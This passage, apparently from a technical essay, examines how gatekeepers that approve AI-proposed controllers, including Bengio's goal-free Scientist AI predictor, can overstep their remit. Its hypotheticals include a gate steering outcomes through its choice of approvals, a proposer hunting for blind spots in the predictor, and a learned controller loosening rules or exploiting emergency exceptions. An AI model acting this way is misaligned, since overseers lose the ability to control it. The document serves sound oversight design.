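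Under Vinge's principle, anyone who approves a more capable system, whether by proof or by another method, has to do so without knowing what it will do in each case. Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to extend their design to agents that use logical induction or other reasoning without proofs. The verifier would then need some other simple test for a good suggestion, and nobody has such a test for most of what people want from AI.

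## Keeping the gatekeeper within its remit

Even if one trusted checker judges every proof, the gatekeeper built around it can gradually gain other powers. At first, the tank's gatekeeper only decided which of two controllers would run. Now it also checks every inflow, substitutes the fallback's inflow when it refuses one, and perhaps adds noise to obscure secret messages. Each addition had a good reason, but together they bring the gatekeeper closer to running the tank.

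### Halting, suppressing, inserting and rewriting

A gatekeeper's remit should list what it may do to a proposed action. The weakest power is to stop the program. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors with this power. In one example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program at its next attempt to send.

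A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite step and can't be repaired later. For example, once a customer has paid a shop, the monitor can block the shop from doing anything other than serving the customer, but it can't make the shop serve them.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors with more powers. Besides soundness, it requires transparency, which means the monitor preserves the meaning of anything that already obeyed the rule.

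| Power | Example | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop a program that tries to send a message after reading a file | Shut down the learned controller |
| Suppress | Drop an insecure login, which is redundant if a secure one follows | Ignore one command and wait for the next |
| Insert | Show the driver a ticket on behalf of a passenger who boards a cable car without showing one | Send a command that no controller proposed |
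| Rewrite (suppress and insert) | Hold back a customer's apples until the customer pays, then release apples and payment together | Replace an inflow of 1 with an inflow of 4 |

A monitor with all these powers is called an edit automaton. It can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finite sequence of actions, by holding actions back until the sequence so far obeys the rule and then releasing them. The delay is acceptable for apples but not for water, which the town needs now. Ligatti and colleagues also prove that all four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties if the monitor must pass on each action of an obedient program before it sees the next, and the program may attempt any sequence. The extra powers therefore help only where the monitor may delay actions or replace them with equivalent ones.

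Another reason the tank's gate needs to insert actions is that water keeps flowing out after a refusal. Schneider describes a similar problem with time. No monitor can enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds" by halting a program, because time keeps passing.

### When the gate becomes an author

Soundness and transparency don't determine what the gate should substitute for a bad proposal. *Predictability of Enforcement* (2011) argues that a good design must also specify how the monitor repairs bad sequences. At a level of 12, an inflow of 1 is unsafe, but 2, 3, 4 and 5 are safe. A gate that may pick any of these makes an operating decision whenever the controller proposes an unsafe inflow.

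Without transparency, the gate could always ignore the controller and send its own commands, which would make it a new controller for the tank that nobody had approved. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement without transparency "conservative" and note that it can enforce any property, though often not usefully.

The remedy is to fix both the content and the timing of anything the gate inserts. For the tank, the fallback's formula fixes the content. For timing, *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020) describes a monitor for industrial controllers that can insert actions only at the end of a scan cycle (the controller's repeating round of reading sensors and setting outputs). It does so when the controller can't act correctly itself. The random noise should also come from a source that the gate can't influence, because if the gate's own code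 generates the noise, that code can control the inflow.

The rule and the program that enforces it should also be separate documents. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) reports Nataliia Bielova's criticism that the theory of edit automata merges the two, so whoever writes the rule must also work out where the monitor drops or adds actions. An auditor then has no separate rule to check the gate against.

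A gate that approves whole programs doesn't need to write anything. Pérez-Acle describes a gate whose only output is a signal that authorises the original program unchanged.

### Steering by saying yes or no

A gate that can only approve or refuse can still steer. Suppose 1,024 proposed controllers all meet the specification, and the gate may pass whichever one it likes. Each bit of choice halves the number of candidates, and ten halvings reduce 1,024 to one:

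log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

The gate could also approve only some of ten harmless updates, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. It would still be sound, because it would never approve anything forbidden, but its choices could determine which company supplies the controller, or whether the tank is run to use cheap electricity or to keep reserves full.

The gate can choose only among the proposals it receives, but this limit weakens over time if the developer's training system learns from each verdict and produces more of what the gate tends to admit. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the gate's discretion covers the programs it may admit but doesn't have to. The gate has no such discretion if people fix the set of admissible programs in advance and it admits exactly those programs.

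Four requirements would remove most of the discretion:

- **Fixed criteria.** The specification, the world model and the rules of proof are public before anyone submits a proposal. If two acceptable controllers compete for one tank, a published rule decides, such as preferring the earlier submission.
- **Deterministic verdicts.** The same file, checked under the same rules, always gets the same answer. The gate ignores who submitted it, and any time limit counts steps of computation instead of seconds, so that a busy machine doesn't change the result.
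- **Stated reasons.** A refusal identifies the condition that failed, for example "at level 12, an inflow of 1 can leave 9", or the first invalid step of a proof. A refusal without a valid reason doesn't count.
- **Repeatable checks.** The gate keeps every file and verdict, and anyone with permission can run the check again on another machine.

Even an interactive proof can be repeatable if the gate takes its random numbers from an outside source and records them. The gate must not be able to keep redrawing them until they produce a particular verdict.

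These requirements make the gate less flexible. It must approve a controller that meets every condition, even if it looks suspicious to an experienced engineer, and reject a harmless one that fails on a technicality. A proposer can also work out from the criteria exactly what will pass. For a small gate, these drawbacks are usually worth accepting, because people can correct a bad rule once they see it, while a pattern of unexplained choices may go unnoticed for years.

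### An AI guardrail without goals

These remedies are harder to apply when the gatekeeper is itself an AI, because no short rule determines its verdicts. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, proposes building one that has no goals. He launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop this "Scientist AI" (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). It would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, and people could use its estimates to block dangerous actions by other systems.

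Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the later design and a formal argument for its safety. The system has three stages:

1. Software converts the training text into statements that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The AI then learns to explain why people say things, instead of learning to talk as they do.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability of any such statement, given the data and a set of starting assumptions. It can also propose intermediate statements that support its estimate, which people can read.
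3. Ordinary code, the scaffold, decides what to do with the estimate. If releasing an answer or allowing an action would raise the risk of harm too much, the code withholds it, and a fallback can take over.

The third stage compares log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Suppose the Predictor estimates that the tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its range this week if the gate refuses a new controller, and a 1 in 100 chance if the gate approves it. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −4.6, a difference of 2.3. If the threshold is 1, the code refuses the controller because the difference exceeds it.

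The main reason to expect the Predictor to stay within its role is that training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. If people act on an estimate, the result can't influence the current round of training, though it may become ordinary data for a later version. Developers also can't choose between versions based on what happened after deployment. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

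Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because the serious harms they consider would require it to underestimate danger very badly or in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that, under their assumptions,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C should both be small, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

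### How well the argument fits a gatekeeper

The argument covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but a gatekeeper also faces a proposer that looks for its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest errors, misuse and questions designed to mislead the system from their argument, so a proposer could still search for controllers that an honest Predictor misjudges. In its announcement, LawZero calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems", which goes well beyond what the paper establishes.

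Even when a Predictor has no goals, someone else may have to choose between its possible forecasts. Suppose the town publishes its forecasts. If the Predictor forecasts a water shortage, residents may fill their bathtubs and cause one. If it forecasts no shortage, they leave their taps alone and there is none. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the scaffold, under explicit criteria that people have audited. The scaffold is the right place for it, but the criteria then become part of the gatekeeper's specification and need the same scrutiny.

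The Predictor might also contain a goal that its readable explanations never reveal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved this problem. They also specify what the software that converts the training text must achieve, but not a complete method for achieving it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, object that judgement can't be separated from intelligence, and that a guardrail as capable as the agent it oversees would leave little reason to use the untrusted agent. The objection is serious for a developer who could use either system. It matters less when someone has to deal with another company's agent, or when a gate requires certificates and so doesn't have to match the proposer's intelligence.

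For the tank, the Predictor could hold the same limited veto as any other AI judge. The threshold, the definition of harm and the list of permitted moves should stay in ordinary code that the Predictor can't change. This division could weaken, because LawZero is also working on extensions that act. A predictor that plans actions and then judges them has a much wider remit than a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say their argument doesn't establish that agents built on the Predictor are safe.

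### Who may change the rules

Anyone who can change the specification can get almost anything approved. Pu and colleagues warn that a system that can revise how it improves itself may also change its validation, access controls, audits and procedures for undoing updates. A higher score may then reflect a change in what the test measures. They want authorisation for any change to the requirements on a system's behaviour.

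A gate that judged changes to its own rules could loosen them step by step. Suppose the tank's gate accepts any new rule that every controller it has already approved would pass. Every change to the lower limit that meets this test weakens it. A controller that keeps the level above 10 also keeps it above 8, so the gate accepts a lower limit of 8, and later 6, 4 and 0. It rejects a stricter limit of 12 because some approved controllers let the level fall below 12.

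No component that can change should both propose a change and judge it, because a fault in its judgement can then produce a bad proposal and also approve it. The same applies to people, so an engineer who drafts an amendment shouldn't also sign it.

Anyone may propose a controller for the tank, and the gate accepts or rejects it. Anyone may also propose a faster checker, which the current checker accepts or rejects by testing a proof of fidelity. Engineers or an AI may propose a new demand limit, but people who didn't draft it must examine the records and sign it. The gate then verifies the signatures but does not assess whether the limit is wise. Only the town council may give the gate a new power, such as setting the valve at times it chooses.

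Schneider sees no value in forcing a distinction between using files and changing people's rights over them, while acknowledging that others disagree. In one of Schneider's access control examples, the same monitor governs both, and whoever creates a program also gains control over it. Under that rule, a learned controller that could create a new checker would control the checker meant to constrain it. The distinction is worth making for a gatekeeper because a wrong transfer of rights affects every later decision, whereas a wrong inflow affects one step.

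### Exceptions and emergencies

Schneider notes that when several monitors watch the same program, an action must satisfy all of them, so adding a monitor never permits anything new. An exception, however, can permit something that every other rule forbids.

Suppose the council lets the level fall to 2 for six hours during a fire. If staff renew the exception every six hours, the tank has a permanent limit of 2 that nobody approved. The learned controller might also benefit from emergencies. If it keeps the level near 10 all summer to save energy, even a small fire will trigger the looser limit. The simple controller should therefore take over in an emergency, and the learned controller should have no part in declaring one.

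An override should require two people, list the actions it permits and end automatically. Any renewal should go through the procedure for amendments. The gate itself should never have the power to take "any necessary action" in an emergency, particularly if it also decides when there is one.

### When the gate refuses too much

Even a sound gate can fail by blocking too much useful work. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, and the gate refuses it along with 2% of the harmless ones. Staff will see about 200 mistaken refusals for each correct one. They will expect the next refusal to be a mistake, and may start sending urgent commands through the maintenance connection. The operator may eventually remove the gate, even though it has refused every dangerous proposal.

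Besides accepting certificates as appeals, the operator should keep a set of harmless proposals that the gate must approve, and test the gate on them after every change. Staff can then report a mistaken refusal as a fault in the gate instead of working around it.

### What an auditor would look for

| Failure | Signs in the records |
|---|---|
| The gate writes its own actions | Valve commands match neither the controller's proposal nor the fallback's formula, or the gate inserts commands more and more often |
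| The gate chooses among acceptable proposals | A repeated check gives a different verdict, or refusals don't identify a failed condition |
| An AI guardrail becomes unreliable or starts to steer | Its estimates cluster just below or above the threshold, or events that it rates at 1% happen much more or less often than once in 100 |
| The rules change without proper control | The same person or program proposed and approved a change, or successive changes all loosen the limits |
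| Exceptions become routine | Staff renew overrides as soon as they expire, or the tank spends more time under emergency limits |
| The gate refuses too much | It rejects proposals from the required collection, or more commands arrive through the maintenance connection |

These signs are useful only if neither the gate nor the proposer can edit the records. Someone who can't repeat the checks may still notice that one supplier keeps winning. If two suppliers are equally likely to win each contest between acceptable controllers, the probability that one of them wins 20 in a row is about one in 500,000. A long run gives the auditor a reason to ask for the files, though it doesn't prove favouritism, because one supplier may submit earlier.

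### Legitimacy, appeal and accountability

An audit can show that the gate followed its rules, but not that the right people made them. Ammann treats this as an open problem for ARIA's programme, which is looking for ways to combine the preferences of the people affected when nobody fully knows those preferences. For the tank, residents and the fire service should help choose the lower limit, since they bear the consequences if it is too low. Ammann also asks which institutions could keep such systems open to audit and challenge after deployment.

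A developer who believes the gate misapplied a rule can appeal by asking for an independent repeat of the check, but one who thinks the rule itself is wrong needs an amendment, which should take longer. Residents who object to an approval also need a way to challenge it, even though they never submitted a proposal. Otherwise, most appeals will come from developers who want the gate to approve more, and the rules will tend to loosen. The council could fund someone to contest approvals on the residents' behalf.

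Accountability has to rest with people. If the tank runs dry because demand reached 6 units, the people who signed the limit of 4 should have to explain what evidence they had. If the gate relied on an AI's estimate, no person wrote the figure that caused the error, so the operator should name in advance who is responsible for relying on that estimate.
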